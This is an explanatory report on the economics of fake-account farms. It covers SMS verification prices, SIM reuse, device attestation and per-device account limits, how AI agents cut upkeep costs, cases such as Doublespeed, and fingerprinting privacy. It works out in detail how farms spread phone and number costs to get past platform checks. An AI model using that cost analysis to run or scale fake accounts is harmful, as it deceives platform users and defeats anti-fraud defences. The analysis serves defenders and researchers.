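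According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index takes prices from four of these at a time. A program collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of platform and country, and the index averages the prices, weighted by stock. If one seller had 9,000 verifications at 10 cents and another had 1,000 at 50 cents, the average would be 14 cents. The index therefore reflects what is for sale, which may differ from what customers buy, and it over-represents sellers who publish their prices.

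The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

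Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. Prices also vary widely between platforms in the same country. A US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. Roozenbeek told Reuters that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly. Dek adds that one SIM card works on hundreds of platforms, so sellers can recover its cost on popular apps and then profit from the others.

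A working account can cost more than the advertised price. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one big seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Dek attributes much of the gap to virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. At the US average of 26 cents an attempt, a verified account would cost $1.24 at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%. Facebook's screening could therefore have affected the real cost more than the seller's list price did.

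The team also looked at the 30 days before 61 national elections. The average price of a verification rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no such link for platforms like Facebook. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so someone who wants to look local needs a local number. Most readers wouldn't notice that a Facebook account posting about an election was registered in another country. The researchers think influence operations were driving up demand. That is plausible, but stricter screening before an election would raise prices too. At the average global prices, the rises come to only about 11 cents per account for Telegram and 15 cents for WhatsApp, which would hardly discourage a political campaign.

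### How far can one SIM card go?

Phone numbers are cheap largely because sellers use each one many times. In October 2025, police in Latvia ran an operation called SIMCARTEL that shut down a service renting out numbers for creating accounts. Europol traced more than 49 million accounts to the service, according to CyberScoop's *Europol dismantles cybercrime network linked to $5.8M in financial losses*. Officers seized 1,200 SIM boxes containing 40,000 active cards, which works out to about 1,225 accounts per card.

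The true number of accounts per card must be lower, because officers also seized hundreds of thousands of other cards and the service had presumably thrown some away. Even 200,000 other cards would lower it to about 204. The Latvian State Police's *International operation "SIMcartel"* reports that the numbers worked on more than 160 online services, so 204 accounts per card is little more than one per service. The operation could have reached its total even if every service had limited each number to two accounts.

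Police have traced nearly €5 million of losses to about 50 million accounts, or roughly 10 cents an account. Either most of the losses remain untraced or most of the accounts earned their users very little from fraud. If most accounts earned very little, even a small increase in the cost of an account would have made many of them not worth creating.

### Adding a phone to the bill

A simple model shows how much more a device check could add:

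C = (*n* + *h*/*a* + *u*) / *s*

- *C* is the cost of each account that survives.
- *n* is the cost of its phone number and internet address.
- *h* is the price of the device.
- *a* is the number of accounts the device supports over its working life.
- *u* is the cost of running the account, including wages, which AI agents may reduce.
- *s* is the share of accounts that the platform doesn't remove before they are useful.

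Without attestation, one computer can pose as thousands of devices, so *h*/*a* is close to zero. Suppose that *n* is 10 cents, *u* is zero and a phone costs $60. The table shows the cost when every account survives and when half do.

| Accounts per phone | Cost if all survive | Cost if half survive |
|---|---|---|
| No device check | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 100 | $0.70 | $1.40 |
| 10 | $6.10 | $12.20 |
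| 3 | $20.10 | $40.20 |
| 1 | $60.10 | $120.20 |

A device check that allows three accounts per $60 phone makes an account about 200 times as expensive as it would be with no check. At 1,000 accounts per phone, the check would add only 6 cents. At 12 accounts per phone, it would add about $5, close to the $4.83 difference between the average price of a phone number in Japan and in the United Kingdom. A platform could impose that extra cost everywhere, whereas a country's SIM rules matter little to someone who can register an account abroad.

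Removing fake accounts multiplies the whole cost of each one that survives, including the phone's share, but only if removed accounts still count towards the phone's limit. If the platform frees the place, the operator loses only the 10-cent phone number. Someone who deletes an honest account might reasonably expect to be able to open another, so a platform would want to free the place in that case but not when it removes a fake account.

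Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, use much the same model to study any resource that several accounts can share. If the resource costs *K*, supports *m* accounts, and each account has a further cost *c* of its own, a platform that assumes no sharing will overestimate the cost by a factor of up to:

(*K* + *c*) / (*K*/*m* + *c*)

If ten accounts share a $60 phone, assuming a separate phone for each overstates the cost per account by a factor of 60.10/6.10, or nearly ten. Maleki and colleagues tested the same effect with phone numbers, using prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts. A single verification code cost 14 cents, while a SIM card that could verify five accounts cost 14 to 42 cents. Assuming a separate code for every account overstated the farm's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the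 price of one code, which is consistent with farms reusing SIM cards but doesn't prove it.

The study also compared raising the price of single codes with capping the number of accounts per phone number. When SIM cards cost 42 cents, a one-cent increase in the price of single codes added a cent for the buyer of one account and nothing for the farm, which was using SIM cards. A cap of three accounts per number raised the farm's bill for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 and left the price of a single account unchanged. The argument for a cap is even stronger for phones, since most honest users already own one and would be affected only if they failed the check or reached the cap.

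Raising a limit can undo much of its effect. The Tor network, which runs on volunteers' computers called relays, limits how many relays can share an internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to control a quarter of the relays that act as directories for hidden websites, depending on the address's share of a relay's cost. These are modelled figures, not evidence of an attack. In the phone example, raising a per-device limit from two accounts to eight would cut the cost of an account by 75%, from $30.10 to $7.60.

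A cap on accounts per phone wouldn't affect some farms. The advertising startup Doublespeed had at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts, and a hacker was able to take control of more than 1,000 of its phones, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. If the accounts numbered in the hundreds, the company had fewer than one per phone. It was apparently willing to pay the full price of a phone for each advertising account, although it was spending investors' money and may not have been making a profit. By contrast, the gift-card network that Meta removed had a disproportionate number of accounts on a few devices.

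### How can a platform count accounts on a phone?

A per-device limit needs a record of the phone that lasts after someone deletes the app or resets the phone. Attestation keys don't provide that record because a reinstalled app creates a new key. Apple and Google let a platform store a few bits of information about each phone on their own servers, without revealing the phone's identity to the platform.

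Apple's version is DeviceCheck, designed to stop people from claiming a free offer repeatedly by reinstalling an app. The app gets a temporary token from the phone, and the platform's server sends the token to Apple. Apple returns two bits and the month when they last changed. The platform decides what the bits mean and can update them through its server. The bits remain after someone reinstalls the app, erases the phone or transfers it to another person, according to Apple's *Mitigate fraud with App Attest and DeviceCheck* (2021).

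Two bits can represent zero, one, two or three accounts, which is enough for a limit of three but leaves no room to record anything else, such as whether the phone has been used for fraud. All of a developer's apps share the same two bits, so a company with several social networks couldn't keep a separate count for each.

Google's equivalent, device recall, provides three bits, enough to count up to seven accounts. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* lists the detection of phones repeatedly used to create abusive accounts as one possible use, but prohibits tracking individual people or devices. Google records the month each bit last changed and keeps the data for three years after the platform last reads or changes it. As with Apple's bits, all of a developer's apps share the values.

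A platform can change a phone's bits only within 14 days of checking the phone. It can therefore mark a phone if it discovers fraud a week after sign-up, but not if a buyer starts abusing the account months later, unless the original phone contacts the platform again.

The two companies' signals of recent activity cover much shorter periods, and Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* leaves each platform to work out how many new keys are normal in 30 days.

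| Tool | What the platform receives | How far back it goes | Largest total it can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's DeviceCheck | Two bits and the month they last changed | Until the platform resets them | 3 accounts |
| Google's device recall | Three bits, each with the month it was last set | Three years after the last read or change | 7 accounts |
| Apple's key count | Approximate number of attested keys | 30 days | No lifetime total |
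| Google's activity level | One of four levels of verdict requests | One hour | No lifetime total |

A limit based only on recent activity is much weaker than it looks. A phone limited to three accounts every 30 days can create 72 in a little under two years. If the phone costs $60, spreading that over 72 accounts instead of three lowers the device cost per account from $20 to 83 cents.

None of these tools covers every sign-up. DeviceCheck and device recall work through the platform's own app, so a platform that also allows sign-ups on its website has to count those another way. Device recall also returns no result if the user's Google account has no Play licence for the app. If the platform treats a missing result as zero, these sign-ups can escape its cap, but if it refuses them, it also turns away honest people who got the app elsewhere. Apple advises treating most failures as a sign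 of risk instead of blocking the user immediately.

Limits also apply only within each company. Apple and Google keep one developer's bits separate from another's, so a phone that has reached the limit on one social network still has a count of zero on the next. A $60 phone that supports three accounts on each of ten unrelated platforms costs $2 per account across the 30 accounts. The cost of a SIM card's phone number can be spread across platforms in the same way.

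### Second-hand and shared phones

The bits stay with the phone, so the buyer of a used one inherits the previous owner's count. If the phone came from an account farm, the new owner may be unable to open even one account. Apple's *DCDevice* leaves developers to decide when to reset the bits, and gives the sale of a device as an example. But Apple doesn't tell developers when a device is sold. Google suggests ignoring or resetting values once they are old enough, because phones change hands.

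Each reset also lets a farm operator use the phone again. Suppose that a platform allows three accounts per phone and that the operator keeps the $60 phone for three years:

| When the platform resets the count | Accounts over three years | Cost of each account |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | $20.10 |
| Once a year | 9 | $6.77 |
| Once a month | 108 | $0.66 |

A yearly reset looks like a reasonable compromise for a platform whose fake accounts are worth a dollar or two each. It keeps those accounts unprofitable, and the buyer of a used phone waits a year at most. If a fake account is worth $10, a yearly reset is too frequent to keep it unprofitable, and honest users with second-hand phones will have to verify themselves another way.

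Reselling used phones also lowers *h*, because a farm's net cost for a phone is the purchase price minus the resale price. If a phone costs $60 and later sells for $30, the device cost per account is half what the earlier examples assume. Honest people who buy these phones inherit the limits the farm has used up.

A family of five sharing one phone needs a limit of at least five accounts per phone, and one person may want separate accounts for work and home. Raising the limit from three to ten would accommodate most households, but it would cut the cost of a fake account from $20.10 to $6.10. The platform could instead allow three accounts freely and ask for further proof before opening a fourth. The cost of a farm's later accounts would then depend on the price of passing the extra check, so the limit would be ineffective if the check were cheap to pass.

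### Does Google's challenge make fraud "economically unviable"?

Zhen describes Google's QR-code challenge as designed to make automated fraud "economically unviable". In the cost model, fraud becomes unprofitable when *C* is greater than *V*, the income from each surviving account. Rearranging the formula gives the number of accounts per phone at which this happens:

*a* < *h* / (*sV* − *n* − *u*)

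If *sV* is no larger than *n* + *u*, the operator loses money even without a device check. Otherwise, the per-phone account limit needed to make the farm unprofitable depends heavily on income per account. With a $60 phone, a 10-cent number, no upkeep and no removals, a farm that earns $2 per account loses money if the platform allows up to 31 accounts per phone. At $50 per account, it loses money only if the limit is one. Phones may also be cheaper. Kushnir, the rival vendor, puts the price of a suitable Android phone at about $30. At that price, the limit for $2 accounts drops to 15, and a farm earning $50 per account would make a profit even with a new phone for each account.

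Google has published none of the numbers needed to calculate this. Its launch post and instructions for the challenge don't give a cap on how many verifications one phone can complete or an estimate of what it costs a farm to pass. Google Cloud's technical documentation says only that moving the check to a phone makes large-scale attacks "more difficult".

Visitors can choose picture or audio puzzles instead, which also limits the cost. Google Cloud acknowledges that click farms can sometimes get past these puzzles, so for now the challenge can't add more than the price of solving one. Maleki and colleagues cite a price from 2013 or 2014 of 70 cents per thousand human-solved CAPTCHAs. Even at a hundred times that price, a puzzle would add only 7 cents per account. Google's description could become accurate for low-value fraud if it removed the puzzles and limited verifications per phone,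 but then people without a suitable phone couldn't pass.

Zhen cites one measured result, an average reduction of 51% in account takeovers. Google attributes this to the wider product combining evidence from registration, login and payment. Account takeover also differs from account farming because it involves stealing an existing account instead of creating a new one.

The nearest public figure for attestation comes from *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025), which reports that apps using Play's integrity features have 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. This is weak evidence about fake accounts. It compares different apps, and developers who adopt the features may take more care over security in general or have different kinds of users. Unauthorised usage also probably refers mainly to people running modified or unlicensed copies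 of an app, which an account farm on genuine phones doesn't need to do.

Platforms probably have better data that they haven't published. Elliott and Lynch advise developers to collect verdicts before acting on them, and to compare them with their existing records of abuse. A platform that did this could count its fake sign-ups before and after it began enforcing the check. Google lists TikTok and Uber among the users of Play Integrity, but neither seems to have published such a count.

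The best precedent concerns phone numbers. The 2014 Google study that Maleki and colleagues draw on found that the market price of verified accounts fell by 30% to 40% while farms relied heavily on free internet phone numbers. Prices recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers that farms abused most. The timing suggests that a platform can raise the price of fake accounts by closing off a cheap resource, though other causes are possible.

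Researchers could look for a similar change after a platform starts requiring attestation, but the Cambridge index alone might mislead them because it tracks the price of SMS verifications, not of finished accounts. If phones became the scarce resource, farms would open fewer accounts and need fewer numbers, so verifications could get cheaper while accounts got more expensive. A better test would follow the price of ready-made accounts on that platform and on a similar one that hadn't changed its checks.

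## What do AI agents change in the economics of account farming?

AI agents lower the cost of running a fake account, but not the cost of the phone, phone number and internet connection it uses. In an illustrative budget, an account costs $11.10 a month with human upkeep and $6.40 with an agent, and the phone accounts for nearly all of the $6.40. The actual saving is uncertain because investigators have found many networks that use AI to write posts but fewer clear cases of AI operating the accounts.

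### Which work can an agent take over?

An account that never does anything looks fake, so somebody has to make it post, reply, scroll and like. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign about a criminal case in Argentina whose instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A worker with five minutes a day for each account would have 15 seconds per post, while a language model can write all 20 posts at once.

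Conversations take more labour than posts because nobody can prepare them in advance. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which AI did part of this work. Social media ads led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a dating agency's receptionist. Those who moved on to Telegram got a mix of automated messages and replies from workers using ChatGPT. A "mentor", also using ChatGPT, then pressed them for larger and larger payments. Because the chatbot handled first contact, staff could concentrate on the men who continued to Telegram.

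Agents can also do the routine tapping and scrolling, often without the repairs that a script needs whenever the app changes.

The other costs don't change. An agent still needs a phone number to receive SMS codes and, as long as attestation keys stay secret, a real phone to pass attestation.

How much a farm saves depends on how much work its accounts need. Someone collecting sign-up bonuses may spend five minutes on an account and never touch it again. At $2 an hour, that labour costs 17 cents, which is the most an agent can save. Farms that only sell likes may already use scripts that cost almost nothing to run. Farms that run romance scams or invented influencers have the most to gain, because their accounts must keep talking for weeks.

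### A month of upkeep

Suppose that ten accounts share a $60 phone, that each phone number costs 10 cents, and that an account lasts a month. A worker paid $2 an hour spends five minutes a day on it, or two and a half hours over 30 days. An agent doing the same work uses 50,000 tokens a day, at $0.20 per million. (Tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge.)

| Cost per account | Human upkeep | AI agent |
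|---|---|---|
| Share of the phone | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Phone number | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Upkeep | $5.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | $11.10 | $6.40 |
| Phone's share of the total | 54% | 94% |

The token price is an assumption for a cheap model, and the result is sensitive to it. At $1 per million tokens, upkeep costs $1.50 and the total is $7.60. At $3.33 per million, the agent costs as much as the worker. The number of tokens matters just as much. If showing the model each new screen takes 2,000 tokens, 50,000 tokens cover only 25 actions a day. At the assumed price, an agent that needed ten times as many tokens would cost $3.00 a month, and the account would cost $9.10.

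With the cheaper agent, any use of a fake account that earns between $6.40 and $11.10 a month becomes profitable. Platforms should therefore expect more farming of low-value accounts, even if their checks work as well as before.

Limits on accounts per phone also control a larger part of the bill. Halving the limit from ten accounts to five adds $6 to the cost of an account either way, but that is a 54% increase for a farm with human workers and a 94% increase for one with agents. The stricter the limit, the less the farm gains by switching to agents:

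| Accounts per $60 phone | Human upkeep | AI agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device check | $5.10 | $0.40 | 92% |
| 10 | $11.10 | $6.40 | 42% |
| 3 | $25.10 | $20.40 | 19% |
| 1 | $65.10 | $60.40 | 7% |

A platform that allowed ten accounts per phone and wanted to raise the cost back to at least $11.10 would have to lower its limit to five.

These figures are for an account that lasts only a month. The farm pays for the phone once but for upkeep every month, so agents save far more on accounts that last longer. Over a year, an account would cost $66.10 with human upkeep and $9.70 with an agent, a saving of 85%. That could make it much cheaper to age accounts for resale.

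Agents could also get more accounts banned, since their typing and scrolling differ measurably from a person's. The cost model divides the total cost by the share of accounts that survive. In the one-month example, agents therefore remain cheaper only if their accounts survive at least 58% as often as those that people run.

### Doublespeed's racks of phones

The best-documented farm of this kind is Doublespeed, an advertising startup whose phones a hacker took over in 2025. Maiberg (2025) reported in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* that customers paid between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, and that the top price bought 3,000 posts, or $2.50 each. AI generated the accounts and the posts, and a person did the last 5% of the work, the "touch up."

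IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* reports that the hacker found about 1,100 phones and provided a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. He could see which computer controlled each phone, which account it had and what tasks were waiting. As proof, he took a picture with one phone's camera that appeared to show the phone on a rack with others. About 200 of the accounts were promoting products. The rest may have done so earlier, or the company may still have been making them look established. "Chloe Davis", an AI-generated middle-aged woman, posted nearly 200 slideshows about her aches and pains, each ending with a picture of a massage roller.

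If the phones ran unmodified software, neither a "genuine certified device" verdict nor a per-device account limit would have exposed these accounts, because the phones were real and there were more than two for each listed account. Press reports don't show whether TikTok requested verdicts from the phones. TikTok requires creators to disclose lifelike AI-generated content, and it responded to news of the network by adding labels to the accounts.

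Penligent's *Inside the AI Phone Farm, What the Doublespeed Hack Exposed* (2026) dates another break-in at Doublespeed to April 2026. The hacker tried to make the accounts post memes calling the startup's investor, Andreessen Horowitz, the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. The memes never appeared. AI-Radar's *Attack on Doublespeed* gives the hacker's own figures of 573 accounts and 413 phones. That would be about 1.4 accounts per phone, so the company may have begun to share phones between accounts, or the hacker may have reached only some of the phones.

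It's much less clear how much labour Doublespeed saves. Its website promised "Never pay a human again", according to Harris's New York magazine profile, *Will AI Grifters Push Everyone Back to the Analog World?* (2026). *Doublespeed*, the company's page on the website of its investor, a16z Speedrun, claims that one person can now do what used to take a 30-person team and $40,000, at a tenth of the cost. But the accounts still needed human input in mid-2026, according to Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*.

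a16z Speedrun lists four employees at the company, but that headcount doesn't settle whether the work was automated. At five minutes per account, one person working an eight-hour day can look after 96 accounts, so four people could manage nearly 400 by hand. They presumably also had software to write and customers to serve, which suggests that automation did a good part of the work, but nobody outside the company has measured how much.

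The phones were probably a manageable expense. At $60 each, 1,100 of them would cost $66,000, about what one customer on the top-price subscription pays in nine months.

### How much do AI models run on their own?

Much of the evidence on AI and fake accounts concerns what the accounts post. According to the blog Media Confidential (2026), The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts fronted by AI-generated people in early 2026. Some posts passed 500,000 views, and none of the accounts carried an AI label. But nobody knows who made the accounts, and a person could have run any of them by hand with a video generator.

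*Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, comes closer to measuring AI-run accounts. It traces a network of at least 686 accounts that tried to influence the 2024 US election and produced more than 130,000 posts, an average of about 190 each. These figures are more reliable than anything a vendor has published about itself because they come from the accounts' public posts.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a more automated operation, in which a business that sold political influence used Claude to write content and to decide when its accounts should comment, like or share. This is the clearest case of a model taking over routine account management. The operation was small, with just over 100 personas according to Candid.Technology, though they engaged with thousands of real users.

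Larger operations have mostly added AI to an existing workforce. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found this repeatedly across different kinds of abuse. In an example from the company's February 2026 report, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish reports on covert campaigns. One of those reports claimed 300 human operators in a single province, even though the user also described AI systems for monitoring, translation and writing. OpenAI matched some of the described activity to real posts but couldn't confirm the staffing.

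By June 2026, some operators wanted AI to do more than write text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions on several platforms. Such code produces an ordinary scripted bot, which runs without a model choosing each step. This is consistent with Meta's statement two months later that attackers weren't yet using agents extensively at scale.

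Surveillance offers a clearer example of AI replacing staff. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) covers an Anthropic report on religious affairs intelligence in China, where a single office using an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that previously took "many teams of analysts". The office did not face the platform checks that farms face, because reading and summarising posts doesn't require accounts that look human. Still, a farm's writing and planning resemble this work closely enough that similar staff cuts seem likely.

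AI companies see only what happens on their own services, and they choose which cases to publish. A farm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers won't appear in their reports, so there are probably more AI-run networks than they report.

### What defenders gain from AI

A farm that rents a model gains a supplier that can read its instructions. OpenAI found a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated comments in batches. Its investigators searched the public internet for the same sentences and found exact matches on X and Telegram, posted by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. A platform looking at any one of those accounts might have seen nothing wrong.

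Operators can avoid that supplier. The Chinese reports mention models that run locally. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, the campaign apparently went ahead without it, because the user returned some weeks later and asked it to edit the campaign's status report.

Platforms and their contractors also use AI to look for coordination between accounts, which doesn't depend on what devices the accounts use. New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026) reports results from two companies that sell such detection. Gudea analysed 3.7 million posts about Bad Bunny's Super Bowl performance and found that fewer than 4% of the accounts produced more than a quarter of the content. Cyabra judged 15% of the TikTok accounts commenting on a controversial jeans advertisement to be fake. The article gives no error rates, and a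 small group of enthusiastic fans could produce Gudea's result without coordinating.

Farms can lose many accounts at once when those accounts have something in common. Floodify, a marketing company that ran 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak, accidentally posted the same video to 7,000 of them, and all of them got banned. Replacing that many phone numbers at 10 cents each would cost $700. If each phone were limited to ten accounts and banned accounts counted toward the limit, the company would also need 700 new phones, which would cost another $42,000 at $60 each. Device limits and coordination detection can therefore reinforce each other.

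AI makes it easier for a farm to avoid posting identical videos, because a model can produce a different version for each account, a service Doublespeed advertised. Accounts with varied content can still be linked in other ways. OpenAI connected one set of X accounts because they had all opened in late 2025, had few or no followers, and repeatedly interacted with another suspicious group. On one occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours. X appears to have suspended the accounts without OpenAI's help. TikTok also treats shared devices as evidence of a common operator, according to Penligent, though a farm with more phones than accounts can avoid sharing them.

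Ordinary users also use ChatGPT to identify scams, and OpenAI estimates that they do so up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate is based on OpenAI's own internal signals. It doesn't measure harm, because one scammer's request may produce a message that goes to thousands of people, while a user's question protects only that user.

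### Cheap accounts still need an audience

An account that earns money from views needs real people to watch, and cheaper upkeep doesn't bring in viewers. "Clipping" agencies, which pay people to post short promotional videos from ordinary-looking accounts, usually offer $1 or $2 per thousand views, according to New York Magazine. At $1, the account needs 11,100 views a month to break even with human upkeep and 6,400 with an agent.

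Many fake accounts fall far short of that. In one update, the Chinese law-enforcement user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions each.

A post's success seems to depend more on the account's existing audience than on the writing. The Rybar-linked user produced seven posts for X from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them online. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. Six posts are too few to prove the point, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same model wrote all six at the same time. If followers matter most, an operator gains more from one established account than from hundreds of new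 ones.

According to Maiberg, Doublespeed's co-founder said on a podcast that 15 of the company's accounts had brought one client 4.7 million views in under four weeks. At the clipping rate of $1 per thousand views, that would be worth $4,700, which is more than Doublespeed's cheapest monthly plan but less than its most expensive. The claim covers only one client, and the company had an incentive to choose a favorable example.

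Payments are also capped, because clipping agencies stop paying once the client's budget runs out, although the videos keep circulating. One agency's founder told the magazine that a campaign costing less than $10,000 had brought nearly 100 million views, or about 10 cents per thousand. At that rate, an account would need 64,000 views a month to cover even the agent's $6.40. If agents led every farm to double its accounts but people watched no more video, the average account would get half the views, and competition between farms would erase some of the saving.

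Political operations don't have to break even. The Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A thousand $60 phones would cost $60,000, a tenth of that maximum.

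## What do device checks reveal about honest users?

Fingerprinting lets websites recognise visitors who have deleted their cookies, and there is some evidence that advertisers use it too. Hardware attestation reveals less to the platform, but Apple or Google may learn which phone is using which app. Cryptographers have designed tokens that prove a device passed a check without revealing which device it was. But a platform that can't recognise a phone also can't count the accounts on it, so newer designs try to solve this by building a limit into the credential.

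### Do advertisers use fingerprints?

A website may use a script that reads a visitor's fonts and graphics hardware to detect bots or to help an advertiser, and the code looks much the same either way. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 255 papers on web tracking, lists automatically identifying a script's purpose as an open problem.

Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024), in *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting for Online Tracking*, tried to infer what fingerprinting is used for from how advertisers react. They had an automated browser visit up to 40 websites about computers so that advertisers would think its user was interested in computers. The browser then visited sites that auction their advertising space inside the visitor's browser, where the researchers could read every bid. In one run they kept the cookies and internet address but replaced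 the fingerprint. They also ran the unchanged version twice to see how much the results varied by chance.

| Measure | Original fingerprint (two runs) | Changed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 0.51 and 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Median bid | 0.25 and 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Chains of linked web requests | 36,446 and 37,929 | 6,345 |
| Chains in which companies shared data | 888 and 895 | 421 |

The drop in traffic is far too large to be chance, so advertising companies' systems evidently react to the fingerprint. It is less clear whether they use it to track people. Advertisers usually bid more for someone they recognise, so a new fingerprint should have lowered the bids, but only the median fell. The false fingerprint may also have made the browser look like a bot, leading advertising companies to cut its visits short.

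The researchers then repeated the test with the cookies deleted, which is when a tracker would need the fingerprint most. Changing the fingerprint reduced the number of chains only from 9,796 to 9,606. They also looked for sites that used fingerprints to restore deleted cookies and found 378 possible cases, but couldn't confirm any by hand. A 2022 study that Vekaria and colleagues cite did detect the practice on 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites.

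In December 2024, Google announced that from 16 February 2025 it would no longer prohibit customers of its advertising products from using fingerprinting. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, replied that businesses don't have "free rein" to fingerprint people and that it doesn't consider fingerprinting a fair way to track them online (Almond, 2024, *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting*).

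### How many websites fingerprint their visitors?

In *Canvassing the Fingerprinters*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025) measured how many websites use the hidden canvas picture. In May 2025 they sent an automated browser to the home pages of the 20,000 most popular sites and a random 20,000 from the rest of the top million. Among the sites that loaded, 12.7% of the popular ones and 9.9% of the others drew a picture suited to fingerprinting and read it back.

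Different services usually draw different pictures, so the team could group the sites by service. No picture appeared on more than 3% of the popular sites. By comparison, an older study found Google's trackers on more than 42% of the pages people visited in Germany. Canvas fingerprinting therefore gives any one company a much narrower view of people's browsing than ordinary trackers do.

On the popular sites, 45% of the pictures came from scripts on public blocklists of advertisers and trackers, compared with 37% on the less popular sites. These figures don't directly measure the share of trackers, because one of the lists has a rule that matches the bot-detection script of Akamai, the most widespread service in the study. Advertising companies also use the same free fingerprinting library as other websites. Luo and colleagues note that the EU's data-protection law requires consent for fingerprinting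 visitors for marketing but not for security. Visitors can't easily check which of these purposes a site has.

Two popular ad blockers reduced the number of sites that fingerprinted users by only about 5%, partly because about half of these sites deliver a fingerprinting script from their own address, and blockers tend to allow such scripts.

The security company Imperva draws a different picture for each customer's website, so it can't use the picture to follow a visitor from one customer's site to another. A platform that wants to count accounts per device only needs to recognise devices on its own service, so it could adopt the same restriction.

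*Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) found that automated browsers miss much of the fingerprinting that real users encounter. In summer 2024, 30 people recruited online each visited 100 websites on their own computers. They opened login pages, accepted cookie banners and solved CAPTCHAs while a browser extension recorded what the sites' scripts did. Of the 3,000 sites, 471 fingerprinted them. A crawler that visited the same pages missed 211 of the 471, or 45%.

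Most of the missed sites fingerprinted people on the home page, which the crawler had loaded. Of the 11 that the team checked by hand, five ran a bot detector after the page loaded, which probably identified the crawler, and four waited until the visitor accepted cookies. Another 15 of the missed sites fingerprinted people only on login and account pages, where fingerprinting plausibly serves a security purpose. Luo and colleagues' crawler accepted cookies but visited only home pages, so its figures are probably too low as well. Neither study shows how often an average person is fingerprinted, because the researchers chose the websites.

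The behavioural checks that distinguish AI agents from people raise a similar problem. According to Vekaria and colleagues, researchers have found that touch gestures on a phone carry roughly 20 bits of identifying information, enough to single out one person in about a million. Others have linked people across devices by the way they type, which probably stays the same when someone clears their cookies or buys a new phone.

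### What does attestation reveal, and to whom?

An attestation contains much less personal detail than a fingerprint. The platform receives a public key and facts that many phones share, such as the Android version and the result of the start-up checks. The key lets the platform link visits, because every signature that matches it comes from the same installation of the same app. This reveals little about someone who is logged in, since the account already links their visits, but it matters more for someone who keeps two accounts apart, perhaps one under their own name and one for a support group. If the app uses one key for both, the platform can tell that they share a phone. Following Apple's advice to create a separate key for each user avoids this.

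Two companies can't match their customers by comparing keys, because each app has its own.

To tell platforms how active a phone has recently been, Apple and Google must link the app to the device, Google for at least an hour and Apple for at least 30 days. They could therefore know that a phone has a particular dating or health app, though they often know this already from running the app stores. App Attest involves Apple only when the app registers a key. A platform that checks Android certificates itself doesn't need to contact Google about each sign-up.

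The records that let a platform enforce a per-device limit, Apple's DeviceCheck bits and Google's device recall, also let it tell that a phone has been there before, even after its owner has erased it. Apple's two bits and the month of their last change could take 4 × 24 = 96 values over two years. If phones were spread evenly among these values, the record would carry only about 6.6 bits of identifying information. But an app that also had the 18-bit fingerprint from the earlier example could use the record to narrow 381 matching devices to about four. Google's rules forbid this use of device recall, but nothing in the stored bits prevents it.

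### How can a phone pass a check anonymously?

Privacy Pass separates the device check from the visit to a website. Researchers developed it in 2018 to spare Tor browser users some CAPTCHAs. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes four roles. The client is the user's device or browser, the origin is the website, the attester checks the client, and the issuer signs tokens for clients that pass.

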